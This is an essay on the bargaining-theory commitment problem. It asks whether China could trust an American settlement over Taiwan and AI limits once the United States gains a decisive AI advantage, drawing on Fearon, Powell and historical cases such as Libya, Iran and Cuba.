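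China's record supports this. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often accepting less than half of the contested land, but had never compromised on sovereignty over Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. In 1982 Britain explored conceding sovereignty over Hong Kong in return for continuing to run it, and Deng Xiaoping refused. But he was willing to wait until 1997 for the handover, and promised that Hong Kong could keep its own system for 50 years afterwards.

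Beijing has therefore bargained over timing and arrangements even when it refused to negotiate sovereignty. A share of AI's benefits probably could not persuade it to give up its claim to Taiwan, but might persuade it to wait. China could promise not to use force for 20 years while maintaining its claim, and receive benefits each year it kept the promise. If Washington stopped providing them, Beijing would be free of its promise. That would protect Beijing at first, since it could still threaten to use force. But if the American lead grew during those 20 years, the threat would weaken each year, and Washington would have less reason to keep providing the benefits.

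## Why is a promise from a state that is growing stronger hard to believe?

A growing American lead would undermine a 20-year bargain because it would change what each side could win by fighting, and so what it could demand. A state that sees such a *power shift* coming may start a *preventive war*, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell modeled when that would make sense, and in their models bargaining can fail even if neither government is reckless, dishonest or badly informed.

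### Why some deal beats war

The argument's starting point is that some deal is usually better for both sides than war, as Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each could pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

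These splits make up the *bargaining range*. If one state would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c₁ on it and c₂ on its opponent, its share can lie anywhere between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The range widens as these losses grow.

An explanation of a war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from finding or keeping a deal, not just that both hoped to win. Fearon gives two main reasons. A state may know things about its strength or resolve that it cannot convincingly reveal, or the two sides may see a good deal but be unable to promise credibly to keep it, which is the commitment problem.

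He found a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided, less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is also a commitment problem. Two states that could not divide an island could avoid fighting by drawing lots for it, with each state's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

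### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, China and the United States compete over Taiwan's future in two periods, before and after the United States gains a decisive advantage in AI. Control over that future is worth 1 in each period, and they can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner keeps control for all remaining periods. The United States would win with probability 0.4 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. China loses 0.1 from a war in either period, whoever wins. In each period, the United States makes a demand, and China accepts it or fights.

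If China fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning control over Taiwan's future for both periods, each worth 1. After subtracting 0.1 for losses from war, it can expect 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits until the later period, its chance of winning is only 10 per cent, and it can expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting. The United States could then demand everything, and China would have no reason to refuse. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to China, even if the United States offers it full control for the whole of the first period. Since that is less than 1.1, China fights now.

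| Outcome | China gets | The United States gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.1 | 0.8, less its own cost of war |
| Peace: China has everything now and nothing later | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A kept promise: China has 0.55 in each period | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The last row shows the deal that both governments should want. A lasting share of 0.55 would give China as much as war would, and the United States would do better than by fighting. If China's share were slightly larger, both would be better off than in a war. The United States could offer this deal sincerely, but in the later period it could take a share of 1 instead of 0.45, and nobody could force it to accept less.

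If China's cost of war rises to 0.3, fighting now is worth only 0.9 to it, so peace is possible. But China still expects to get nothing later, so it must receive at least 0.9 at once. To avoid a war, Washington would have to give Beijing nearly everything it wants over Taiwan before the American advantage arrived. Under the plan to win first and bargain afterwards, the concessions would come only after that advantage arrived.

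### The general conditions

Fearon's own model has an endless series of periods. The rising state makes a demand in each, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The declining state attacks at the start if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning before the shift, and p₂ is its chance afterwards. The declining state's cost of war is c, measured relative to the value of controlling everything for one period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain next period is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now.

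The left side is the improvement in the rising state's odds, discounted because it comes later. The right side is the cost of war, which counts for less as δ approaches 1 because a patient state weighs a one-time cost against a permanent stake. Patience therefore makes the declining state more likely to attack. If the rising state's odds went from 0.4 to 0.9, a declining state with a δ below about 0.44 would never attack, because it would care too little about later losses.

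Powell's condition is more general:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting, and M₂ is what the declining state can secure. B is the value of everything in dispute from now on, t is the present period and t + 1 is the next. The left side is the growth in the rising state's power over one period. The right side is what remains of B after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting, which is the value that peace preserves. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than that in a single period. Powell finds the same mechanism in wars over the advantage of striking first, and in models of coups and civil wars.

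The worked example narrowly fails to meet this condition. Its left side is 0.1, and its right side is 0.1 plus whatever war would cost the United States. It fails because Powell allows for the most generous later division the rising state could credibly offer, in which that state keeps only what it could win by fighting. China would then get a little over 0.1 in the later period, just enough to keep the peace. In the example China gets nothing in that period, because the United States makes the demands. If the American odds rose to 0.95 and war cost the United States less than 0.05, even the most generous credible division would be too small to keep the peace.

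So the outcome depends partly on who would set the terms after the shift in power, and Beijing has little reason to expect to set them itself.

### What a declining state is afraid of

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the other state to attack. His main example is July 1914, when German leaders saw Russia's army growing and were willing to risk a general war. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could press harder in the Balkans, which might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to avert an attack by promising restraint. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push further, whatever it intended in 1914. He claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing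 to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Beijing's position over Taiwan would be similar. It could doubt an American promise without expecting American troops to land in Fujian, because a later president could receive Taiwan's leader at the White House, sell the island whatever it asked for, and recognise it as a state if its voters wanted that. A dominant United States could take each of these steps safely. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and describes the commitment problem as a large part of the danger.

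Sincerity does little to make such a promise believable. In Fearon's model, the two states know each other's motives perfectly, and the deal still fails because the situation gives one of them a reason to break it. Models in which a strong state shows restraint to prove its good intentions address doubt about what that state wants, which is a different problem.

But the worked example assumes that a dominant United States would want everything it could get over Taiwan, which may be wrong. Washington has lived with the status quo for decades and may not want formal independence for Taiwan. For peace to hold in the example, what China receives now and what it expects later must add up to 1.1. If China expected to keep 0.5 later because Washington wanted no more than the other half, 0.6 now would be enough.

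This is probably the best reply to the model, though Beijing would have to guess American aims over several presidencies. A Chinese analyst could point to the resolution before Congress that would treat Taiwan as an independent country, or to Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from within. An American could answer that no president has recognised Taiwan in more than 40 years, but throughout that time China could have retaliated in ways that seriously hurt the United States.

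### When should Washington make the offer?

Aschenbrenner would make the offer once an American victory was certain. That could be before or after the military advantage is ready to use, and the two cases are very different.

Before the shift, China has leverage because it can still fight, and Washington would concede a good deal to prevent that. But Washington would soon be able to take back anything it promised for later. China should therefore want immediate concessions that cannot be withdrawn. Very few of the possible terms qualify, and the main ones that do, chips and model weights, would reduce the advantage Washington was trying to gain.

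After the shift in power, China has no leverage. It would probably accept an offer to preserve the status quo, since fighting would get it less, but it could accept the offer without believing it. China would take the benefits while they came and assume that they might stop. It would also avoid doing anything irreversible in return, such as dismantling an AI programme, unless Washington forced it to. In that case, China would be complying because of the force rather than the offer.

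Washington cannot solve this problem by promising early how it will act later, because Beijing can predict how weak its own position will be by then. Publishing the plan might even do harm, because Beijing would learn roughly when its leverage will run out.

The most dangerous moment, which may be the one Aschenbrenner has in mind, is when everyone can see that the United States will win but it has not yet won. China would then have the strongest reason to use its remaining power. The models support his view that an offer is needed then to prevent an attack. They also suggest that the offer would have to be very large and that China would have to receive most of it immediately.

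### Is Taiwan itself a source of power?

So far we have assumed that the thing in dispute does not affect who would win a war, but territory often does. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide land, where each division sets the odds of winning a war in the next period. One might expect a single concession to lead to so many others that the weaker state would rather fight at once.

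He finds that it usually would not. The states never fight as long as the land can be divided finely and a small transfer only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. The state making demands repeatedly asks for the most the other will give up without a war. These concessions stop at a rough balance if extra land adds little to a state's chances of winning, but if it adds a lot, the state that began with less land is almost or completely eliminated.

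War becomes possible if the land is effectively indivisible, perhaps because of nationalist feeling, or if a single transfer would sharply raise the recipient's chance of winning a war. The Winter War of 1939 may be an example. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Powell adds that a small jump in the chance of winning is probably not enough. If war would destroy a fraction d of what is in dispute, he finds that fighting is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the chance of winning would have to rise by at least 0.25, for example from 0.4 to 0.65.

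Control of Taiwan would itself make China stronger to some extent. Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Then What?* (2022) that underwater sensors based there would help China find American ships and submarines in the Philippine Sea. The effect of the chip factories is harder to judge. China might not be able to run them without foreign machines and materials, but the United States would lose its main supply of advanced AI chips, which could matter more than China's gain. It is a guess whether these effects add up to a jump of a quarter. The jump would be smaller if Washington first built enough factories elsewhere.

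Beijing could make the transfer smaller by offering to keep troops off the island after unification, as its earlier white papers did. But Washington would have reason to doubt that offer, since nothing would prevent Beijing from sending troops later. The commitment problem therefore applies to both sides, which helps explain why Washington would be reluctant to give China the 0.9 that the second version of the example calls for. Once the United States was dominant, control of the island would matter much less to the balance of power, so Washington could be generous but would have no need to be.

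Aschenbrenner's deal would also have China accept limits on its AI, and these may affect its future bargaining power even more than Taiwan does. Each limit China accepted would make it less able to resist the next demand, whether over inspections, chips or Taiwan. If advanced AI is as important to military power as Aschenbrenner believes, the deal fits the version of Fearon's model in which the weaker side ends up with almost nothing.

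### Slow and uncertain shifts

In the worked example, the whole shift happens in one step, but real shifts are usually slower. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". They also quote A. F. K. Organski's observation that the weaker side started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century. That fits a China that is falling behind, but it does not show that the weaker states fought *because* they were falling behind. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

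When power shifts more slowly, the rising state has more time to compensate its rival. Suppose the dispute has six years left, control of Taiwan is worth 1 a year, the United States starts with a 0.4 chance of winning a war, and the losses from war are very small. Fighting at once is worth 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, to China. If the American chance jumps to 0.9 after a year, fighting is then worth only 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. China would need 3.1 in the first year to make waiting worthwhile, but a year's control is worth at most 1. If the American chance rises by 0.1 a year instead, China needs 1.1, which is still slightly above that limit. At 0.05 a year it needs 0.85, and peace becomes possible. A slower shift therefore makes peace much easier, but even a steady shift can cause a war if enough is at stake in the remaining years.

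Doubt about whether the shift will happen also makes peace easier to reach. In the two-period example, China's cost of war is 0.1. If the American odds stay at 0.4, China can expect 0.5 in the later period. If there is an even chance that they rise to 0.9 instead, peace is possible, but China must receive 0.85 in the first period. It would need only 0.6 if it expected no shift, so even the possibility of American dominance raises what Beijing would need now.

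The United States has a lead of four to nine months, and nobody knows how to convert it into military power, so Beijing could reasonably think the chance of a decisive shift is well below 50 percent. This is a good reason not to expect a preventive war soon. It is less reassuring about the proposals, because they assume the shift happens, and some of their advocates expect it to happen fast.

### What nuclear weapons change

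China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could cost far more than Taiwan is worth to either. In the endless version of the model, with δ at 0.9, permanent control over Taiwan's future is worth 10. Fighting before the shift gives China a 60 per cent chance of that, worth 6, minus the cost of war. If war is so costly that China could not threaten it later, the most it can get from peace is 1, everything in the first period. China therefore attacks only if war would cost it less than 5. (Fearon's inequality does not hold at such costs, because it would put China's later share below zero.)

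China's losses from a nuclear war might easily be 100 on this scale, ten times the value of controlling Taiwan's future for ever. Even a 5 per cent chance of one would then add 5 to China's expected losses from fighting, and China would not attack, even to avoid a large loss of bargaining power. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the theory predicts a war over Taiwan.

But an American promise does not become easier to believe when a war would do great harm. If China is unwilling to fight, it has to accept whatever terms Washington sets, both now and later. China is protected because a nuclear war would be just as terrible for the United States, which limits how far Washington can push. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might be able to disable China's nuclear weapons. If it could, the same shift that gave Washington its advantage would remove that protection, and Beijing would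 have to consider how long its deterrent would last.

A rising state can also reduce its rival's incentive to attack by making victory worth less. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) shows this with trade barriers. A rising power that leaves trade barriers in place makes the market smaller, so its rival has less to gain from a trade war. For Taiwan, the nearest equivalent would be moving chip factories off the island, which would make it less valuable economically. But the Communist Party wants unification for reasons that have little to do with factories.

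### Shifts that a state chooses

In Fearon's model, power shifts without any government deciding to shift it. In reality, governments decide to build weapons, and their rivals watch them do it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added this decision to the model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their version, there is no preventive war if the rival is certain to notice a build-up. If stopping the build-up by force would harm the rival less than allowing it, the state expects an attack and does not start building. If stopping it would harm the rival more, the state builds and the rival puts up with it.

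The danger comes when a rival might not notice a build-up. The state is then tempted to build up in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion, even if the state is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

AI progress is only partly visible from outside. Satellites can photograph data centres, and companies announce their larger models, but nobody outside a laboratory can be sure what models it has not released or what the armed forces are doing with AI. China could therefore mistake an ordinary American lead for a decisive one and attack. Washington also only partly controls whether AI development continues. American companies build AI mainly to make money, so a threat from Beijing would not stop them unless the US government made them stop.

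If Beijing underestimated American strength, Washington would find it hard to correct the mistake. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing that its army was good, since Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A United States with a new way into Chinese military networks would be in the same position. China could block the method if Washington demonstrated it, but might not accept that it had lost without a demonstration.

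### Could they bargain over the lead itself?

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that fears attack does not agree to rise less. In his model, two states can negotiate over the sources of their future strength as well as over territory, and they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The rising state gives up some of its future power, which limits what it can later demand, so the declining state no longer has to rely on the rising state's goodwill.

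States have done this. After the First World War the United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain and Japan, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed to limits and scrapped ships, including some still under construction. Chadefaux also cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the French and German industries most useful for war under a common authority. The naval example also shows the method's weakness, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty system, and the limits lapsed two years later. But battleships take years to build, so the other governments at least had time to respond.

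The first version of the worked example, in which war costs China 0.1, gives a rough idea of the terms. If China had full control in the first period, the American odds could rise to 0.8 without a war. For every 0.1 of control that China did not receive in that period, Washington would have to accept later odds that were 0.1 lower. If China received 0.8, the odds could rise to 0.6. If it received 0.6, they could not rise at all.

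Chadefaux lists several reasons why such bargains fail, and most of them apply to AI. Some sources of strength, such as knowledge and experience, are almost impossible to hand over or give up. Governments could count and limit chips and data centres, much as they once limited battleships, but they could not make researchers forget a better way to train a model. Other capabilities arrive in one large step, as a country's first nuclear weapon does, and a decisive AI system might too. Growth is also hard to bargain away, because the AI that strengthened the armed forces would also produce medicines and profits, and a president would have to explain to voters why they should wait for those benefits.

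Chadefaux also suggests, more tentatively, that the most dangerous pairing is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. The autocracy's leaders expect to be in power long enough to suffer from the decline, so they want large concessions at once, while the democracy's leaders, who face elections, are reluctant to make them. He warns that nobody can observe how patient a government is. Still, Xi may well be in office after the next two American presidential elections, and a president who gave up part of the American lead would have to defend that decision in the first.

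Despite these obstacles, a bargain over the lead is the only one discussed here that would remove the cause of the commitment problem. The verified slowdown that the *AI 2027* team now recommends would be one such bargain. Washington would have to agree to it while the outcome was still uncertain, and would give up the dominance from which Aschenbrenner wants it to negotiate.

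## Have weaker states believed the assurances of stronger ones?

In the bargaining models, Beijing has good reason to doubt a promise from a United States that is pulling ahead. Real governments have differed on whether to trust a much stronger state. Some refused American demands because they expected to suffer whether or not they gave in. Others accepted American assurances, and two of them, Libya and Iran, came to regret it.

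### Why a threat needs a promise

Thomas Schelling argued that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if stopping brings safety. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he added that the promise of safety is harder to make when the gunman wants his victim to move. A victim ordered back a mile has to believe that obeying will save him and that he won't then be ordered back a second mile. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping one's word could show this in advance. The United States now asks Beijing only to hold still on Taiwan, but a settlement after an AI race would require China to retreat, for example by accepting limits on its AI.

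Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which whatever makes a state's threats more believable makes its promises of restraint less so. Troops on a border make a threat more convincing, but they also suggest that the attack will come even if the target complies. By various counts, American threats have succeeded in only 18 to 31 per cent of cases, and Pauly argues that doubtful assurances often explain the failures better than doubtful threats. The figures may overstate how badly coercion works, because governments that expect to give in often do so before anyone threatens them openly.

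Even a sincere government may end up punishing a state that has complied. If it has imposed sanctions over several issues, it may keep them after the target gives way on one. Allies, legislators or a new president may want more than the leader who made the deal. Complying may also reveal something, such as a hidden laboratory, that leads to new demands. China would have reason to fear all three. Washington restricts trade with it over human rights as well as military technology, Congress has its own views on Taiwan, and inspectors in Chinese AI laboratories would learn a great deal.

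Todd Sechser gave a different reason for defiance in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A strong state can fight without losing much, so it is likely to make more demands. The weak state resists the first demand, sometimes even in a losing war, to show that it will resist later ones too. Sechser's weak state therefore hopes to deter further demands, whereas Pauly's sees no point in complying because it expects the punishment either way.

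The two accounts call for different remedies. Sechser suggests side payments to compensate the weak state for looking soft. Pauly replies that such payments don't ease the weak state's suspicion that it will be punished anyway. A share of AI's benefits might therefore help with the first problem but not the second. Unlike the formal commitment problem, neither requires power to be shifting, so Beijing could have both worries even after the American lead had stopped growing.

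### An experiment on power and restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested whether power makes assurances harder to believe. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an invented crisis set in 2025 and imagined advising the president. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatens to put pressure on nearby American forces if Washington refuses. Its president adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over.

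The experiment varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a (fictional) 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands, and others that China was pressing Vietnam to renegotiate it.

Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so later even if Washington gave in. Both ratings used a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Respondents also chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to refusing it even if more than 100 Americans would die. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer.

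| | China has military superiority | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | about 0 |
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power reduced respondents' belief in China's assurance, but it increased their belief in the threat by about twice as much, so on balance they were more willing to comply with a strong China than with a weak one. A record of restraint made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist, without weakening the threat.

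The effect of power on assurances is small, less than a fifth of one step on the scale. It falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance under the strictest correction for multiple tests (p = 0.067), but meets that standard once the analysis controls for respondents' age, party and other traits. The effect of restraint is larger and easily remains significant after the correction.

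These results are evidence against the simple claim that dominance defeats itself. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that if the target already believes the threat, extra power might add little to it while still making the assurance less credible. Beijing would probably already believe the threats of a United States with a decisive strategic advantage.

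The respondents were citizens, and leaders may think further ahead. The *Supplemental Appendix (Online)* by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) separately analyzes the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree, as a rough stand-in for officials. In this group, restraint had a larger effect on willingness to resist (−0.39), while power no longer had a clear effect. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

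The experiment also reverses the roles in the proposed settlement, where Chinese leaders would be judging an American promise. In the experiment, China's conduct towards Vietnam changed what Americans themselves expected of China, and this effect probably carries over. If leaders reason in the same way, Beijing will judge American assurances partly by how Washington has treated other countries.

### South Africa and Iraq

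Pauly studied four governments that the United States pressed to give up nuclear weapons programmes. That pressure is a fair parallel to asking China to accept limits on its most powerful technology.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Washington wanted South Africa to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Internal South African documents show that the country's leaders saw nothing to gain, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but in 1986 Congress passed broad sanctions over apartheid. The sanctions served a good cause, but they removed the reward for signing. South Africa built a small arsenal in secret and dismantled it only when its white leaders expected to hand power to a Black majority.

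After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons and admitted inspectors but would not admit everything it had done. It tended to disclose only what it thought foreign governments already knew. In recordings that American forces captured in 2003, Saddam Hussein tells his advisers that Iraq can have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had grounds for thinking that inspections would not end the sanctions. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

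The United States wanted to change how both governments ruled, or to remove them. Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had the same aim in China. A promise of noninterference would do little to reassure Chinese leaders if they believed that Washington shared Amodei's wish to weaken autocracies from within.

### Libya gave up its programme

Governments with something to lose cite Libya more often than any other case. In 2003 its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, was negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain over his nuclear and chemical weapons. The invasion of Iraq that spring made him more willing to make a deal, but also more afraid that the two governments would disarm him and then attack. In October the two governments seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American negotiators later played the Libyans a secret recording about their purchases, which showed them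 that confessing would reveal little new.

On December 13, with the deal almost complete, American troops captured Saddam. Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for more assurance. Prime Minister Tony Blair phoned him on December 17 and said that Britain and the United States would respond well to a clear admission. Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up the weapons. By the following September its imported nuclear materials had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full relations, and in 2006 Britain signed a letter promising not to use force against Libya.

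In 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and he threatened to crush them. The United States, Britain and other NATO members bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. According to the memoirs Pauly compared, President Obama's senior advisers did not raise the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene. They were trying to prevent a massacre. A few junior staff worried that Iran might conclude it needed nuclear weapons.

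An American assurance did help persuade a frightened Muammar Qaddafi in 2003, and in the final stage of negotiations it probably mattered more than another threat would have. Eight years later a different president broke it, and there is no sign that his advisers considered it first. This is a serious problem for a guarantee on Taiwan, which would have to last for decades, because officials in a future crisis could overlook it too.

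Libya was still far from having a bomb, so keeping the programme might not have saved Qaddafi. Washington had given Libya no written guarantee, and the case does not show that Bush and Blair were lying in 2003. Even so, in 2018 the newspaper of North Korea's ruling party called compromise with "imperialists" essentially "a death sentence" and gave Libya as its example. Beijing had abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and then saw the operation help to overthrow the government.

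### Iran kept its centrifuges

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States and five other powers, including China. Obama's negotiators had learned to deal with some of the problems Pauly describes. They separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights, so that Iran could get relief from the nuclear sanctions without settling the other disputes, and they limited Congress's part in the decision.

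President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although his administration had at first certified that Iran was complying. He restored the sanctions and threatened foreign companies that kept trading with Iran, so the five remaining powers could do little to make up for the American exit.

Iran made its concessions of 2013–15 when its oil exports were down to just over one million barrels a day. Exports fell to that level again in mid-2018 and below half a million in 2020, but this time Iran expanded its nuclear programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreement's limit. The comparison is rough, but lost trust is a plausible explanation for the different response. Another is that Trump had increased US demands, to a list of twelve.

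President Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

The American promise to Iran lasted three years. Washington broke it because voters chose a president who had campaigned against the deal, not because American power had suddenly grown, which is the cause described by the models in the previous section. Beijing would face that risk even if the balance of power did not change.

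Libya had shipped its equipment away, but Iran had kept its centrifuges and its knowledge, and could respond by using them when the United States left the nuclear deal. A Chinese negotiator who compared the two would probably offer only concessions that China could reverse. Even reversible concessions give limited protection. In June 2025, with another round of talks scheduled, Israel attacked Iran, and nine days later American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

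### Mao and the American promises of 1950

Beijing also has its own experience of American assurances in a crisis. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border, while Washington insisted that it had no designs on China. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, argued in 1992 that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong that the United States was aggressive and led him to dismiss its later promises. Mao concluded that war with the Americans was inevitable and sent his army into Korea that month.

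Mao had another reason for doubt. In January, President Truman had signaled that he would stay out of a fight over Taiwan, but less than six months later he sent the Seventh Fleet.

Better assurances might not have kept China out. The historian Chen Jian has argued that Mao began preparing to intervene in the summer, before the crossing, and that he also wanted a victory over the Americans to advance the revolution at home and abroad. Either way, a poor country without nuclear weapons went to war with the strongest state in the world, which had hundreds of them. Anyone who expects Beijing to accept terms simply because the United States is far ahead has to explain why China would be more cautious now. The best explanations are probably China's greater wealth and the far more destructive weapons on both sides.

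### Why it is easier to prove resolve than restraint

States regularly convince each other that they would fight, but have much more trouble showing that they mean no harm. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives three explanations for the difference.

A state that is gaining power has a motive to look friendly while others can still stop it. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led institutions, and American observers could not tell whether it was content with them or waiting until it was stronger. Yoder treats China as the rising state, but in the proposals for a settlement the United States is the rising state. Until its advantage was secure, Washington would promise restraint whether or not it was sincere, so Beijing would learn little from the promise. Beijing would learn much more from how Washington behaved afterwards, but by then China could do little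 in response.

Restraint is also hard to demonstrate. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by threatening in public, because it will never have to back down, but a peaceful one usually has to give up something useful to show its intentions. If the United States withdrew forces from the Pacific to reassure China, it would also be weaker against North Korea, and Japan would worry. Even an honest US government would therefore prefer gestures that give up little, which a dishonest one could copy. Voters also make promises of restraint less credible. In the experiments that Yoder reviews, the public punishes leaders less for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat, or does not punish them at all.

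A state often cannot tell why a rival has acted against it. Americans have this trouble with Chinese claims in the South China Sea, which might concern fishing, oil and national pride or might be a step towards controlling trade routes. Chinese officials could have the same trouble with American chip controls. Washington might want only to keep advanced AI out of China's army, or it might want to hold back China's whole economy. Either way, it has a reason to claim the narrower aim.

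Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. A declining state can hedge by opposing the rising state to a limited extent however the rising state behaves, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. It can also pull back from a region and see how the rising state uses the added freedom. China could do this now by reducing its military activity around Taiwan for a year and watching whether Washington used the calm to move towards recognising the island. If Washington did, China could resume the activity.

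### Promises that strong states kept

The best example of a lasting American assurance is probably the one that helped end the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. He also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. But Pauly cites research in Russian archives indicating that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept the promise about Cuba without the one about Turkey.

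In 1962 the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and could no longer protect the island, yet the United States did not invade in the three decades that followed. An American assurance can therefore survive a very large shift in power. The promise covered only invasion, however. Washington kept its embargo on Cuba, and the CIA went on supporting sabotage there after 1962. An invasion would also have brought heavy losses, and for most of those three decades few Americans wanted one.

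Beijing would have some reason to trust an American promise not to recognise Taiwan as a state, because any breach would be public and recent presidents have shown little wish to recognise Taiwan. It would have less reason to trust a promise to limit military help to the island, which Washington could break quietly and might badly want to break in a crisis.

Otto von Bismarck is an older example. His Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and, with its German allies, France in 1871. He took no territory from Austria, and then used treaties to persuade other powers that the new Germany wanted nothing more. France and Russia did not form an alliance against Germany for about two decades. But Germany had annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, and France was never reassured. Bismarck's successors let a treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and within four years Russia had allied with France.

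Bismarck kept his promises partly because Germany had strong neighbours that could combine against it. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state also has reason to protect its reputation for keeping its word if it expects to need other states' cooperation. A United States with a decisive strategic advantage might need that cooperation much less. Its reputation would then give Beijing the least assurance just when Beijing was relying on it most.

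### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese leaders have described American promises as sincerely made by top leaders but unreliable in practice. In a March 2022 call, President Biden told Xi that the United States did not seek to change China's system and did not support Taiwan's independence. According to China's foreign ministry, Xi replied that he took these remarks very seriously, but complained that some people on the American side had not acted on them. His complaint resembles Pauly's point about allies and legislators who want more than the leader who made the deal.

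That August, Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, although Biden had said the military thought the trip was a bad idea. A week later, in its white paper on Taiwan, Beijing accused forces in the United States of professing a one-China policy while acting against it.

In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visit by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relations with the island. Congress then voted almost unanimously for Lee to come, and President Clinton gave him a visa in May. China recalled its ambassador and began firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer. The United States had never been stronger relative to its rivals, so a Chinese official could reasonably treat the episode as evidence of how it behaves when little constrains it. But he would also have to weigh Clinton's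 statement in Shanghai in 1998 that Washington did not support Taiwan's independence.

Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, co-wrote *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012) with the American Kenneth Lieberthal. Wang wrote that arms sales to Taiwan had continued even as relations across the strait improved. In his account, this fed a Chinese suspicion that Washington would disregard China's interests for as long as China was the weaker power. If that view is still common in Beijing, American dominance would itself be a reason to distrust a settlement Washington offered.

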